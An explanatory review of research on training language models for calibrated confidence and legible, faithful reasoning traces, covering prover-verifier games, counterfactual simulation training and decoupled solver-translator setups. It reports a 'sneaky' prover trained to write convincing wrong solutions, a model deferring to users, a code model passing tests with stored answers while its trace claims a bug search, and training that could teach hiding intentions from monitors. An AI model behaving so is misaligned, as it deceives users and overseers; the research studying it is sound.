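Calibration improved greatly on unfamiliar questions, which included a commonsense test, but an average gap of 21 percentage points is still poor. The reward is also based on the answer and the stated confidence, and does not directly discourage a persuasive argument. A chatbot could state 40 per cent confidence that the glass will overflow and still explain the overflow so well that readers ignore the number.

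Damani and colleagues tested only models. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to stated confidence. People answered reasoning questions, saw a model's answer, and could revise their own. Seeing the answer raised their overconfidence by 4.2 percentage points. Seeing the model's confidence as well raised it by 7.6 points, but didn't make people significantly more accurate than seeing the answer alone. The models were badly overconfident, so the result is a reason to correct their confidence scores before showing them. It doesn't show that people would ignore accurate scores, and the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that wording matched to a model's real confidence would help.

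### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Training for correctness alone can also make a model's working harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model this way on school maths problems. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

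The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was right. The larger model, the prover, alternated between two roles. In its "helpful" role it tried to write right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role it tried to write wrong ones that did. The verifier then trained again with the new solutions included, and the process repeated. The prover's reward was

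- s × V′ if V′ is above 0
- −1 otherwise

V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score it gives the prover's other attempts at the same problem. The sign s is +1 if the solution is correct and the prover's role is helpful, or if the solution is incorrect and the role is sneaky. Otherwise, s is −1.

Over several rounds of training, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were right. This is encouraging because people took no part in the training. But the prover was only about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 80 per cent for one trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

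They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was right. People got no better at judging those solutions as training went on. That comparison comes from a pilot with design flaws, but it fits the results of Wen and colleagues.

Training also became unstable when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. A verifier may need to be capable enough to follow a clear argument, but not so capable that it can follow an unclear one.

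The method needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it only on school maths. It could be useful for arguments with missing premises. A sneaky prover arguing for walking to the car wash would probably leave out the need to bring the car, and the verifier would have to learn to notice the omission. But the verifier might instead learn that "drive" is usually the right answer, without learning anything about arguments. To prevent this, training would need to include errands where walking is fine, such as buying a gift card.

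### Explanations that predict other answers

A rationale can also earn a reward for helping readers predict what the model will do next. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave a second model, the simulator, a question, the first model's reasoning and its answer. The simulator then predicted the first model's answer to a related question:

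score = 1 if the prediction matches the model's actual answer, and 0 otherwise

When a trace failed this test, the model rewrote it, where possible, until the simulator could predict correctly. Training then favoured the successful traces. The score doesn't depend on whether either answer is right. A trace containing "I remember that the water level stays the same in this puzzle" could score well, because readers could infer from it that the model may fail when the ice contains a steel bolt.

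In one version, the original question contained a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the related question was the same one without the cue. Training made the traces much more useful here. On one set of logic questions, the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator identified rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. The trained model still deferred to users, but it had learned to disclose this in its traces. Asked whether eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, it gave reasons for saying yes, wrote that it would adjust its answer to suit the user, and then said no.

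The other version used more varied questions, such as the same question with "most" changed to "least". This is closer to testing understanding in the working sense, and the gains were much smaller, about 2 percentage points. On the two sets where the traces became more informative, seeing the trace as well as the answer improved predictions by 1.5 points before training and by 2.4 and 3.0 points afterwards. On two other sets, predictions improved because the model's answers became more consistent. Hase and Potts chose questions where the simulator disagreed with the model about the right answer, so large gains may have been hard to achieve.

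Skill at one version didn't carry over to the other. Training also helped little with cues against an option rather than for one. The simulators were all models, so we don't yet know whether people would make better predictions from these traces. The proposed tests with floating objects could answer that question.

### Training for faithful traces

Other researchers reward faithfulness more directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* includes training on a code-repair task in which a model can pass the visible tests with a table of stored answers while its trace describes a search for the bug. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses a model called Pinocchio to check whether five links in a robot model's reasoning are consistent, and uses the results as a reward. A robot model that described reaching left while its arm moved right would lose reward.

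Researchers use the word "faithful" for different things, so these methods may not fix the same problem. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) penalises small models for reasoning steps that another model flags as invented. This makes a trace more accurate about its subject, but an accurate step may still have had no effect on the answer. Learning to mention hints doesn't necessarily make a model faithful either, since Zaman and Srivastava argue that mentioning a hint is separate from describing the rest of the reasoning.

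### Useful traces and readable traces

The reasoning text that trains a model best may not be the easiest for people to follow. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on questions such as which employer someone worked for while also working at a particular university. All the training examples had correct answers, but the reasoning varied in kind. Training on traces from DeepSeek R1 gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. Training on short traces that a program had built to be correct gave much lower accuracy.

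People found the program's traces much easier to follow than R1's. When asked how much they agreed that they could follow every step without confusion, they gave the program's traces a median rating of 4.84 out of 5 and R1's 3.46.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on reasoning traces that cited the wrong facts. After this training, one model wrote that it needed a fact about an air force college, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". Correct traces led to right answers on only 28 per cent of test problems. They conclude that developers should separate the text used for training from the text meant for readers.

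Their results don't show that readability itself makes a trace less useful. The program's traces only named a time relation and quoted a fact, whereas R1's were long and varied, so length or detail could explain the difference. Participants also rated how clear the traces seemed, but didn't have to find errors in them. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people judged answers somewhat better with R1's traces than without them. Still, the accurate but unintelligible solutions at OpenAI are separate evidence that training for right answers can make text harder to follow.

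### Separating the working from the explanation

If the working and the explanation are separate, a model can solve a problem in whatever text works best and then write a different version for readers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) kept the answers of one model, the solver, fixed and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The solver got 57.0 per cent of school maths problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9 per cent. A single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3 per cent. The translations also became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

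Separating the translator from the solver also removes the need to train the original trace to look good. Kirchner and colleagues warn that such training could teach a model to hide its intentions, which would make the trace less useful to developers watching for misbehaviour. Readers get a shorter, clearer text, but they lose the doubts and false starts that might have alerted them to a mistake. The text is also essentially a post-hoc explanation, because the translator preserves the solver's answer, whether or not it is right, and need not reflect how the solver reached it.

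The translator's reward therefore matters a great deal. Rewarding it for approval would recreate the problem that Wen and colleagues found. A better reward would be 1 when a reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. A translator explaining why the glass will overflow would then benefit from stating the assumption that ice keeps its volume as it melts, because readers could use it to reject the wrong answer.

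Even this reward could favour persuasion if the solver were usually right. If 95 of every 100 answers were right, a translator that convinced readers to accept every answer would earn 95 per cent of the maximum reward. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers would cut that to 50 per cent, so the translator would have much more to gain by exposing mistakes.
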